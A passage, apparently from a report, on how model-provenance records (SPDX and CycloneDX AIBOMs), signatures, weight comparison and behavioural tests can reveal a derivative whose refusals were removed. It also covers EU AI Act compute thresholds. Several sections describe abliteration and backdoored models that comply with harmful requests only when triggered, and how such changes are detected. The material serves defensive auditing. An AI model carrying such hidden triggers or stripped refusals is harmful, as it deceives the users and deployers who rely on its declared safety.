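| Field | Type of content | Entries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| `safetyRiskAssessment` | One of four fixed levels | One |
| `limitation` | Free text | One |
| `informationAboutTraining` | Free text | One |
| `metric` | Pairs of names and values | Any number |

The safety risk assessment looks the most promising because a program can filter by its fixed levels. SPDX's *SafetyRiskAssessmentType* lists them as serious, high, medium and low, where "low" includes no risk. These levels come from a method that EU authorities use to check the safety of products in general, and differ from the categories in the EU's AI Act.

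A level does not show what the risk is or whether it differs from the parent model's. B might be rated "high", and so might an unmodified model that suggests doses of medicine. There is no level for "not assessed", so an author who has not assessed the risk has to leave the field out. B's publisher might sincerely choose "low" if they think of B as a research tool.

The `limitation` field is for anything the model cannot do or does badly. SPDX's example is a model that people cannot use on data from a certain demographic group. The field takes only one entry, so a sentence about refusals would have to go in the same entry as every other limitation. The description of `informationAboutTraining` mentions fine-tuning, so a publisher could explain there how they made B. The `metric` field is mainly for prediction quality, but SPDX also mentions robustness and fairness, and an author could add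 a compliance rate under a name they choose.

SPDX is better at describing how things are connected. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists the allowed relationships, and several would be useful for the chain from A to G:

- `descendantOf` can link B to A.
- `copiedTo` can link E to F, which is a plain copy.
- `trainedOn` and `testedOn` can link a model to the datasets used.
- `hasEvidence` can link a model to a test report.

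The `modifiedBy` relationship identifies only what modified the model, and none of the other relationships describes a change in behaviour.

SPDX can also avoid the ambiguity of Hugging Face's empty `base_model` field. ISO's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026) includes two predefined relationship targets, `NoneElement` and `NoAssertionElement`. A's developer could use the first to state that A descends from no other model, and F's uploader could use the second to make no claim about where F came from.

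The ISO document is a draft international standard based on SPDX 3.0, with the same 15 AI fields. It would replace the 2021 edition, which describes an older version of SPDX. SPDX (2026) released the first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January and warned that features might still change. SPDX had not announced a final version on its news page by August.

Bennet (2026), who co-chairs SPDX's work on AI and datasets, summarises the candidate in a slide presentation, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*. The number of relationship types has grown from 59 to 76, and SPDX has updated the AI profile. The general improvements include more information on provenance and on compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act. A new safety profile covers documents showing that cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial equipment meet engineering safety standards. Bennet does not mention refusals, but plans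 for the second candidate include a profile for threats and controls, which might be a more natural place for them.

### The CycloneDX model card

CycloneDX calls its AIBOM an ML-BOM, for machine learning. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first published in March 2026, explains how to write one using version 1.7 of the format. The model is a component, like a library in an ordinary SBOM, and has an object called `modelCard` for structured information. The object has three main parts:

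| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| `modelParameters` | Learning approach, task, architecture, datasets, inputs and outputs |
| `quantitativeAnalysis` | Test scores and charts |
| `considerations` | Users, use cases, technical limitations, performance tradeoffs, ethics, fairness and environmental impact |

The learning approach is a typed field with five values, including "supervised" and "reinforcement-learning", none of which would distinguish B from A. Authors can add other properties as name-value pairs, and the guide shows one called `tune_method` with the values `sft` (supervised fine-tuning) and `rlhf`. B's publisher could enter `abliteration` there, but a program would find it only if it searched for that word.

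The `considerations` field has sections for fairness and environmental impact but not for safety. Loss of refusals would fit in several of the other sections. The guide describes technical limitations mainly as data that the model handles badly and conditions that make it perform worse. Ethical considerations cover known risks in using the model. Performance tradeoffs might also suit a model that gives up refusals in return for answering more questions. Two publishers who agree about what they did could therefore record it in different places.

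According to the guide, test results can help readers decide whether a model is "reliable, safe, or better than another". The benchmarks it lists cover language, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and images, but not refusals. An author could still add a refusal test, because the name of a score is free text.

One of the guide's examples gives a model's score on a knowledge test as 58.2, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval should contain the score, but whoever wrote the example seems to have centred it on the 95% confidence level by mistake. A program that checks only the file's structure would accept these numbers, just as it would accept a wrong compliance rate.

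CycloneDX lets an author identify a model by its repository, revision and even individual file, which is useful when one repository contains several quantised versions. But this only helps if authors include these details, and the guide's example of a pedigree doesn't give a revision for the parent.

CycloneDX's developers based the model card on the TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, which Google has since archived. They acknowledge that AI has changed a lot since then and plan to improve the card significantly in future versions.

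### Model B in both formats

Suppose B's publisher edited A's weights to remove refusals, then measured a compliance rate of 90% on a public set of unsafe requests. An honest SPDX entry could look like this, leaving out required fields such as the supplier and licence:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:model-b",
    "name": "model-b",
    "ai_safetyRiskAssessment": "high",
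    "ai_limitation": "Does not refuse harmful requests",
    "ai_informationAboutTraining": "Weights edited to remove refusals",
    "ai_metric": [
      {
        "type": "DictionaryEntry",
        "key": "compliance rate",
        "value": "0.90"
      }
    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:example:model-b",
    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": ["urn:example:model-a"]
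  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:example:model-b",
    "relationshipType": "testedOn",
    "to": ["urn:example:unsafe-requests"]
  }
]
```

The same information in CycloneDX could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "someone/model-b",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/someone/model-b@4f1c2ab",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
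        "name": "developer-a/model-a",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/developer-a/model-a@9ae27d0"
      }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "quantitativeAnalysis": {
      "performanceMetrics": [
        {
          "type": "Compliance rate on unsafe-requests",
          "value": "0.90"
        }
      ]
    },
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": [
        "Does not refuse harmful requests"
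      ]
    },
    "properties": [
      {
        "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:tune_method",
        "value": "abliteration"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A person reading either version will understand what happened to B, but a program will have more trouble because the most important facts are in the least structured parts.

| Fact about B | In SPDX | In CycloneDX | Can a program filter on it? |
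|---|---|---|---|
| It comes from A | Typed relationship | Typed list of ancestors | Yes |
| Somebody edited the weights | Free text | Named property with any value | Only by guessing the wording |
| It no longer refuses | Free text | Free text | Only by guessing the wording |
| Its compliance rate is 90% | Named value | Named value | Only if it knows the name |
| Which requests the publisher used | Typed relationship | Part of the score's name | In SPDX, yes |
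| Its general level of risk | One of four levels | No equivalent field | In SPDX, yes, but without the reason |

### What a search would find

Suppose a school authority has AIBOMs for 10,000 models and wants to exclude any whose refusals somebody removed. It could start by searching for every descendant of A, which would find B but also the harmless derivative that someone fine-tuned to draft contracts.

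Next it could search SPDX records for models with a safety risk of "high" or "serious". This would find B if the publisher had rated it that way. It would also find models that are risky for other reasons, and miss every model without an assessment.

A search of the free text for "refus" would find "Does not refuse harmful requests", but it would also find "Sometimes refuses harmless requests", which is nearly the opposite problem. It would miss descriptions such as "uncensored" or "answers everything".

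Searching for test scores is no easier. One publisher might report a compliance rate of 90%, another a refusal rate of 10%, and a third an attack success rate of 90%. The first two could describe identical behaviour, but a program that searched for high numbers without accounting for the metric names would find only the first. If the third came from a test with jailbreak prompts, it would not be directly comparable with the others.

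The authority could use a language model to read the free text, and the model would probably handle the different wordings well, which somewhat weakens the case for typed fields. But a language model cannot recover a fact that the publisher left out, and a dedicated field might prompt publishers to think about refusals.

### A study of 97,940 AIBOMs

OWASP, a software security organisation, has a tool that takes a Hugging Face model's identifier and automatically generates an AIBOM in CycloneDX format from the model's public page. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (July 2026) ran this generator on a large part of the site and reported the results in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*.

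They began with records of 2,942,466 models and kept those with more than 100 downloads. This left 97,940 models, most of them for generating text. They generated an AIBOM for each one and deliberately left any gaps unfilled.

The OWASP tool also scores each AIBOM for completeness out of 100, by counting fields in five categories:

```
category score = (fields present / fields in category) × weight
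final score    = sum of category scores × penalty factor
```

The penalty factor reduces the total by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, or by 20% if four or more are. It takes off another 5% if five or more fields from a second group, classed as important, are missing.

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Mean points before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100.00% | 20.0 |
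| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The mean final score was 54.31. The points in the last column add up to about 57, and a 5% penalty would reduce that to about 54, so most files probably lost 5%. Scores ranged only from 46.60 to 68.70, and half of them were between 50.90 and 58.10.

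A score of 54 is less informative than it seems. The 20 points for required fields cover details such as the format's name and version number, which the generator can supply without the model's publisher. The metadata score was also almost the same for every file. Most of the variation came from the model card score, which had a correlation of 0.888 with the final score, partly because it has the largest weight.

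The results for individual fields are more useful:

| Field | Files that contain it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 211 | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0 | 0% |
| Information about training | 0 | 0% |
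| Metric | 0 | 0% |

Nearly every file had an entry in the description field, but all but 211 of those entries were placeholders. Erfan and colleagues checked only whether the other fields were present, not what they contained. "Slow on old laptops" would therefore count as a technical limitation, the same as "answers every harmful request". The 9.76% with a safety risk assessment likewise includes any assessment, whatever it concluded and whether or not it mentioned refusals.

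The study lists no field for the parent model, so naming one doesn't improve a publisher's completeness score. The 269 files with the highest score included many for quantised copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A copy like E could be among them even if its page never mentioned refusals.

### Gaps in the pages and gaps in the generator

The generator gets its information from the model's page and does not test the model. If the page omits that someone removed the refusals, the AIBOM will omit it too and still be valid. In the chain from A to G, the generator might pick up a warning from B's page. C's publisher wrote a new card without one, so the AIBOM for C would contain no warning, and neither would the one for E. The generator cannot read F's page because F is in another registry.

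The AIBOM could even make the problem harder to notice. A company that receives a well-formed file from a recognised tool may assume somebody has checked the model. A digital signature would not help, because it can show who produced the file but not what they left out. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to treat the existence of an AIBOM as evidence that it is complete.

Some of the missing information was probably on the pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction limits may have affected which fields appear. Their results don't fully distinguish information the generator missed from information the pages lacked, but the patterns suggest which is more likely for each field.

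| Pattern | Example | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The field is missing from every file | Intended use, metric | The generator |
| Nearly every file has a placeholder | Description | The generator |
| The field is more common for well-documented models | Technical limitations, safety risk assessment | The pages |

The generator apparently did not use the text of model cards to fill in the fields. Hugging Face has a standard section for test results, and many publishers use their cards to explain what a model is for, so it is hard to believe that none of 97,940 fairly popular models had a stated purpose or a test result on its page. The placeholder descriptions are similarly suspicious. Laufer and colleagues found that most models on the site have a card, and those cards can't nearly all have lacked a useful description.

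Technical limitations, by contrast, appeared in 49.04% of the files for models with both a research paper and a named dataset, but in only 7.16% of the files for models with neither. The same generator produced both groups of files, so the difference must come largely from the models' pages. Safety risk assessments similarly appeared in 28.57% of files for models with a licence, a dataset and a paper, but in 1.33% of files for models with none of the three.

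Even these figures could be too low, because the generator may have missed limitations that a publisher described in unusual words. Comparing a random sample of pages with the generated files would show whether it did. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 files by hand, but against the generator's own score reports. This confirmed that they had recorded the scores correctly, but didn't show how much the generator had missed.

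The two kinds of gap need different fixes. Better extraction would help with information already on a page, and it could be applied to every model at once. Bennet describes a tool that also combines information from Hugging Face, GitHub, user guides and other sources, and flags conflicts between them, for instance over licences. It might find a warning on GitHub that a publisher had left off the model card. It could not supply information that doesn't exist because nobody has tested the model or written about its refusals.

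Either gap could affect even an honest publisher. Suppose B's publisher measures the 90% compliance rate and enters it in the test results section of B's Hugging Face page. The generator would probably still leave the result out of B's AIBOM, because the metric field was missing from all 97,940 files.

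## Checking a lineage claim with signatures, weight comparison and behavioural tests

Every entry in a model card or an AIBOM is somebody's claim. The company building G, the homework helper, can check such claims by verifying a signature, comparing the model's weights with those of other models, and sending the model harmful requests and counting how many it answers.

| Check | What the company needs | What it can learn | What stays unknown |
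|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file, its signature and the signer's public key | Who signed the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the signer's statements are true or complete |
| Weight comparison | The weights of the model and its possible relatives | Which models it probably descends from | How it behaves |
| Behavioural test | A working copy, a set of prompts and a grader | Its compliance rate on those prompts | Its behaviour on other inputs, and what caused it |

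### Signatures and attestations

Signing starts with the file's hash, or fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the first eight characters of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes would show the company that E and F are the same file.

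A hash alone doesn't show who published a file, because a person who replaces the file can also replace the hash shown beside it. The publisher therefore signs the hash with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that hash. The check fails if even one weight changes. Free signing tools include Sigstore, for general software, and OpenSSF Model Signing, for models.

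A publisher can also sign a statement such as "the file with this hash was made from the file with that hash". This attestation identifies the exact version of the parent.

In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues extend signing to the whole process of making a model. Their Trusted AI Bill of Materials has signed, versioned records for the training data, training code, settings, weights and the software that runs the finished model, with links from the finished system back to everything that went into it. The testing stage has its own attestation, so a tester could sign a compliance rate for a particular file. Safronov and colleagues argue that, by contrast, publishers write model cards without any independent check, and that SPDX and CycloneDX do not cryptographically tie a model to its training data.

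Checking signatures helps most when somebody changes a component after its owner signed it. If a training dataset no longer matches its signed hash, the check fails, and the user knows to investigate. But a dataset that already contained harmful examples when its owner signed it would pass.

Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" does not always mean "secure". Their scheme assumes that the data providers, the signing authorities and the signing system are themselves trustworthy. They also leave the question of how to withdraw an attestation for future work. Suppose a tester signs a compliance rate of 5% for F and later discovers that the grader was faulty. The signature remains mathematically valid, so the company needs some way to learn that the tester has retracted the result.

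A signed lineage statement can still be incomplete. An honest publisher of the adapter that Cao and colleagues trained on Alpaca could sign a statement listing the parent, the dataset and the training settings, and every check would succeed, but a reader would not learn that the model's refusals had weakened.

### Inferring a missing parent from the weights

If F's page names no source, the company can look for relatives by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) measures closeness by subtracting one model's weights from the other's, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. For example, if a model had only three weights, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, a derivative with 0.51, −0.20 and 0.08 would be at a distance of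 0.0005, while an unrelated model with −0.30, 0.40 and 0.20 would be at 1.01. Real models have billions of weights, but the researchers found that a sample of 100 neurons from each model was usually enough.

The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which model came first. Horwitz and colleagues use upload dates to determine this. In more than 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face, the parent was the older upload 99.73% of the time. They also found that 99.41% of quantised models have no children, so their program never assigns one as a parent. For merges, it uses the parents named in the model card where these are available.

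They tested the program on three families of models:

| Family | Correct parent | Correct with an earlier weight-based method | Correct if every model gets the most common parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.9% | 32.8% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.1% | 50.5% | 36.8% |

The rule about quantised models matters a great deal in some families. Without it, accuracy for the Llama family fell to 36.6%.

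These figures are impressive for a method that doesn't run the models, but they mostly measure agreement with what publishers declared. When a model has no declared parent, its parent may be harder to identify. Errors also accumulate along a chain of models. If the program had an 80% chance of finding each parent, independently of the others, it would trace all three steps from E back to A about half the time.

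Deleted models also make lineage claims harder to check. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 parent models, of which 1,612 had disappeared from Hugging Face. One of these, a version of Stable Diffusion, left 3,038 broken references. If Hugging Face deleted B, nobody could match C to it without a saved copy or fingerprint of B.

*modelDNA* describes a tool that makes such fingerprints. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool takes around two minutes to read 100 to 300 megabytes of samples, instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. The stored fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes, so a hub could keep the fingerprint of a model it had removed and use it to recognise descendants without still distributing the model.

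The tool compares a model's fingerprint with those of 37 well-known foundation models and estimates the probability of descent. It reports a match at 90% or above and labels anything between 50% and 90% unresolved. Its developers chose these cautious thresholds because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. On a benchmark of real models, it identified the correct parent in all 13 scored cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The developers interpret this as no errors at a small scale, and they say that even a strong match is "statistical consistency, not proof".

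For the company building G, the choice of reference models is a bigger problem than the error rate. A database of foundation models would probably contain A but not B. A scan of F might correctly show that it descends from A, which could reassure the company when it should be concerned. To find B, somebody would have to fingerprint the edited models too.

Small changes are also hard to classify. The tool labelled one lightly fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a quantised copy because its weights were almost identical to the parent's. Quantising a model to 4 bits or fewer can appear to change its weights as much as light fine-tuning does. The tool might therefore also label a model as a quantised copy if someone had removed its refusals with a small edit.

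### Taking a merge apart

Because a merge is roughly a weighted average, the same samples can be used to estimate the proportions. If a merge is 70% B and 30% D, each sampled weight would be about 0.7 times B's value plus 0.3 times D's. A program can search for the proportions that best fit hundreds of thousands of samples.

The simple version of this search fails because the parents usually descend from the same model and have nearly identical weights. The modelDNA developers require the proportions to add up to one, then subtract one parent, x₀, from everything:

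```
merge − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + ...
```

This removes the large part the models share and leaves the differences that fine-tuning made, which are much easier to tell apart. Monarch-7B's creator published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still flagged the result as ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

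The user has to supply the candidate parents, so the company could test whether C contains B only if it already suspected B. In another test, the developers left out a model's real parent and supplied its grandparents, and the tool attributed 44% of the model to one of them. The tool correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but the proportions were meaningless as a description of how the model was made.

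In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare models after subtracting the patterns that training produces in any model with a similar design. On their benchmarks, the score perfectly separated related models from independent ones, even after pruning or quantising. It also distinguished related models from distilled ones, which learn from another model's answers without starting from its weights. The score is symmetric, so, like Horwitz and colleagues' distance, it can't show which model is the parent.

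*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) instead infers lineage from the effect of training. A model assigns higher probability to text it was fine-tuned on, and its descendants should inherit some of that increase. The paper gives the example of a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a specified model and wants to confirm that the contractor used it.

### Reading the files around the weights

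Comparing weights is slow for millions of models, so some researchers use the small text files published with each model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. Most have a configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers. The paper's program learns from the names of these settings and the repository's tags, then predicts missing metadata, including the method of derivation. For example, a setting called `quantization_config.bits` is a strong sign that a model has been quantised.

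The program predicted the method correctly for 91.4% of models. Average accuracy was 66.7% when each method counted equally, because the program did worse on rare methods. When the researchers gave rare methods more weight in training, this average rose to 82.3%, but accuracy across all models fell to 77.3%.

The researchers then used the program to fill in missing methods and licences for 167,089 models. The number of lineage chains with traceable methods rose from 31,795 to 131,788. However, the program takes the links between parents and children as given and predicts only the method used to make each child. Its categories include fine-tuning, adapters, merging, quantising, pruning and distillation, but none describes a change in behaviour. Removing refusals need not alter any setting, so B's configuration file could be identical to A's.

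A model's configuration file occasionally contains the name of its parent. In the file for the chatbot rockchatbot, the `_name_or_path` entry is `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`, the model it was loaded from. The configuration file is therefore worth checking early when tracing a model's origin by hand.

The model card is an even more obvious place to look, and a simple search of its text works surprisingly well. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) examines HuggingBench, a set of tests built from Hugging Face data. In one test, a program must find the parents of 2,055 derivatives, 94% of which are fine-tuned models. The best method in the original study, TransE, learns from the network of links between models, datasets and other items.

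Podstawski compared TransE with a program that needs no training. It collects every model name in the derivative's card and ranks them in order of appearance. The benchmark's creators had removed the metadata block, so the program could use only the prose.

| Method | Correct parent in first place | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 44.2% | 0.549 |
| Reading the card | 54.2% | 0.542 |
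| Names from the card first, then TransE's suggestions | Not given | 0.831 |

The mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point if the correct parent comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the points. The two methods score almost the same, but combining them scores far higher, so they evidently succeed on different models.

The result suggests trying the simple method, reading the card, before building a complicated one. But reading the card only recovers the publisher's claim about the parent and doesn't verify it. It would also fail for F if the uploader had written nothing about F's source.

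Podstawski also found that in three of HuggingBench's four collections of background facts, the identifiers did not match those in the main list of models, datasets and apps, so recommendation programs attached facts to the wrong items. One language model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, received the facts for an unrelated web app. Each collection had passed 34 checks of its format and identifiers, and only a comparison of the names exposed the error. A company that merged AIBOMs from several suppliers could make the same mistake and attach B's warning to a harmless model.

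### Telling refusal removal from ordinary fine-tuning

None of these methods distinguishes B from a version of A fine-tuned to draft contracts, partly because of the labels available for training a method to do so. A copy of the Model Atlas data on Hugging Face lists QwQ-32B-abliterated as a "finetune" of QwQ-32B. The model's tags include "abliterated" and "uncensored", but a program that learned from the relation field would treat it like any other fine-tuned model.

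A more promising approach is to study the difference between the parent's weights and the derivative's. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract one from the other and split the result into separate patterns, ordered by strength:

```
W_derivative − W_parent = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...
```

Each term is one pattern, where σ is its strength, v describes the internal activity that triggers it, and u describes what it adds to the model's activity. The strongest patterns tend to correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. In popular chat models, for instance, the researchers found patterns related to mathematics, emoji and prompt-writing for the image generator Midjourney.

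The researchers also tested models that comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered uses by watching for unusual activity along these patterns, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. This monitors a model in use but doesn't directly produce a label for its lineage record. The researchers keep 40 patterns for each layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers, and somebody has to work out what they mean. The method also needs the parent's weights to be reliable. Without them, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

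Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate such patterns into ranked lists of words. Their best method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But they knew which word to look for, which a real investigator would not.

Most usefully, they trained control models on the same prompts but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. In one, words associated with refusal ranked highly for a model with a hidden tendency to comply with harmful requests, but the control showed that these words reflected the fine-tuning in general rather than the hidden behaviour. An investigator who finds refusal words in a weight difference therefore can't assume that somebody removed the model's refusals.

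*Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely. In tests on models with deliberately hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

A limited search found no published method for telling, from the weights of a parent and a derivative alone, whether someone removed the refusals. Abliteration might be a good starting point because it suppresses one known direction in the model's internal activity. A researcher could find that direction in A and check whether the difference between A's and B's weights lines up with it. Any such method would need controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, including models that became safer and models that lost refusals by accident.

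### How many prompts a behavioural test needs

The most direct check is to give two models the same harmful requests and compare their compliance rates. To find out whether B's publisher changed A's refusals, a tester needs B and the exact version of A it came from. If the company building G only wants to know whether F is suitable, it can measure F's compliance rate alone.

The number of prompts depends mainly on the size of the change. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two compliance rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of prompts per model is:

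```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
```

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 19% to 74%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.154 + 0.192) / 0.55², or about 9 samples per group.

| Parent's compliance rate | Derivative's compliance rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 74% | About 9 |
| 19% | 39% | About 77 |
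| 19% | 29% | About 280 |
| 19% | 24% | About 1,050 |

The unmodified and modified models in Sokhansanj's study differed by more than the gap used in the first row, so deliberate refusal removal takes little testing to detect. Nine prompts is too few in practice, because the formula is rough for small samples and a slightly different version gives 12, but running 30 or 40 would take only minutes.

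Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. With 50 prompts and a parent at 19%, a tester could reliably detect only a rise of about 25 percentage points, and many accidental losses are smaller than that. Cao and colleagues' 288 requests would be just about enough to detect a rise of 10 points from 19%.

Testers can often use fewer prompts if they compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt. The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but closely related models usually refuse the same requests. Suppose the derivative newly answers 10% of the requests and newly refuses 5%, a net rise of 5 points in the share answered. A paired test, which uses only the requests where the models differ, would need about 470 prompts instead of 1,050.

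Testing many models is likely to produce false alarms. If a hub tested 10,000 derivatives whose refusals hadn't changed, about 500 would show a statistically significant difference by chance, and half of those would appear more compliant. The hub could retest the flagged models with new prompts before labelling any of them.

The same uncertainty applies when someone checks a published rate. If B's publisher reports 90% compliance from 50 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so a second tester who measured 82% would have no reason to accuse the publisher of lying.

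### Prompts and graders

These calculations assume that the prompts are a fair sample of the requests that matter. A thousand rewordings of one question about phishing provide little more information than the original. An overall compliance rate can also hide a large change in one subject. Suppose 5% of the prompts are about hacking, and fine-tuning raises compliance on those from 19% to 74% without affecting the rest. The overall rate rises by less than 3 points, and a tester would need about 3,400 prompts to detect that reliably. A few dozen hacking prompts would be enough if the tester analysed them separately.

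Random grading errors make real differences between models look smaller. If Sokhansanj's weaker grader, which matched human labels 68.3% of the time, were equally likely to err in either direction, a true rise from 19% to 24% would appear as less than 2 points, and detecting it would take about 11,000 prompts per model. Paying for a more accurate grader is usually better than running that many prompts.

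Mistakes that affect one model more than the other are worse, because extra prompts don't correct them. When the judge in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study marked single-letter replies as unsafe, more prompts would only have made the false result look more certain. A tester should read a sample of each model's answers, especially those where the verdict changed.

Using two judges helps somewhat. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7% of the adapters' answers, and the study's conclusions were the same with either judge. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and human judges.

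Cao and colleagues stopped each answer after 128 tokens (words or parts of words). That is enough to see whether a model starts by refusing, but it may not be enough to see whether a model that starts helpfully gives any dangerous detail or declines halfway. They also had the models choose the most likely next token every time. Many applications add some randomness, so a user who asks the same question several times may get an answer that the test never produced.

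### Changes that appear only on some inputs

A model can pass a large, well-graded test and still have lost its refusals in situations the test didn't cover. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only in response to a trigger, such as a rare string of characters or a topic. If B complied with harmful requests only after such a trigger, its compliance rate on ordinary prompts could match A's, however many prompts the tester used.

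A new language or system message can expose similar unintended gaps, so the company should test F inside G, under the conditions in which pupils will use it.

If that test uses 300 well-chosen requests and F refuses them all, F's true compliance rate on requests of the same kind is probably below 1%. The result sets no such limit for languages, subjects and settings that the company left out.

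## Whether risk classification can see a behavioural change

Suppose safety testing shows that F answers most harmful requests. Whether anybody owed the company building G a warning depends partly on how the law classifies the model and the people who changed it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for general-purpose models, but the main criterion for a changed model is how much computing power the change used, regardless of its effect on refusals.

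### The one-third rule

The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. They have further duties, such as safety evaluations and incident reports, for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

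EU guidance uses the term "downstream modifier" for someone who changes another developer's model. The EU AI Act does not settle when such a person becomes a provider, as the law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. Under paragraph 62 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change, under paragraph 63, is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

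Some modifiers won't know the original figure and can't estimate it. The Commission gives them a fixed threshold instead.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | One third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Only that the original is another general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 |

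The figure of 10^23 in the last row is the level above which the Commission usually treats a language model as general-purpose.

The European Commission gives three reasons for the rule. It expects a model modified with that much compute to differ enough from the original that authorities and other companies need new documents. That much training also implies a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. And if the original has systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, calls it primarily forward-looking, and says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

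The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this part. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) altered only one paragraph, about codes of practice. In May 2026, the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 text. The Commission's AI Office has also explained, in published answers to common questions, that duties may change with how much a model is modified and who controls the result, according to CADE Project's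 *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The rule treats the same edit differently depending on who makes it. If A's own developer removed A's refusals, the Commission would still regard the result as the same model, and the developer would have to keep its documentation up to date unless an exemption applied. If someone else makes the edit, the one-third test determines whether they have any duties.

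### How far below the threshold refusal removal falls

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (adjustable weight) and each token of text. Suppose A has 8 billion parameters, its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and B's publisher removed its refusals by fine-tuning on 10 million tokens:

```
compute       = 6 × parameters × tokens

training A    = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23
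threshold     = 7.2 × 10^23 / 3               = 2.4 × 10^23
fine-tuning B = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6)  = 4.8 × 10^17
```

The fine-tuning used about 500,000 times less compute than the threshold. The table compares it with other changes to A.

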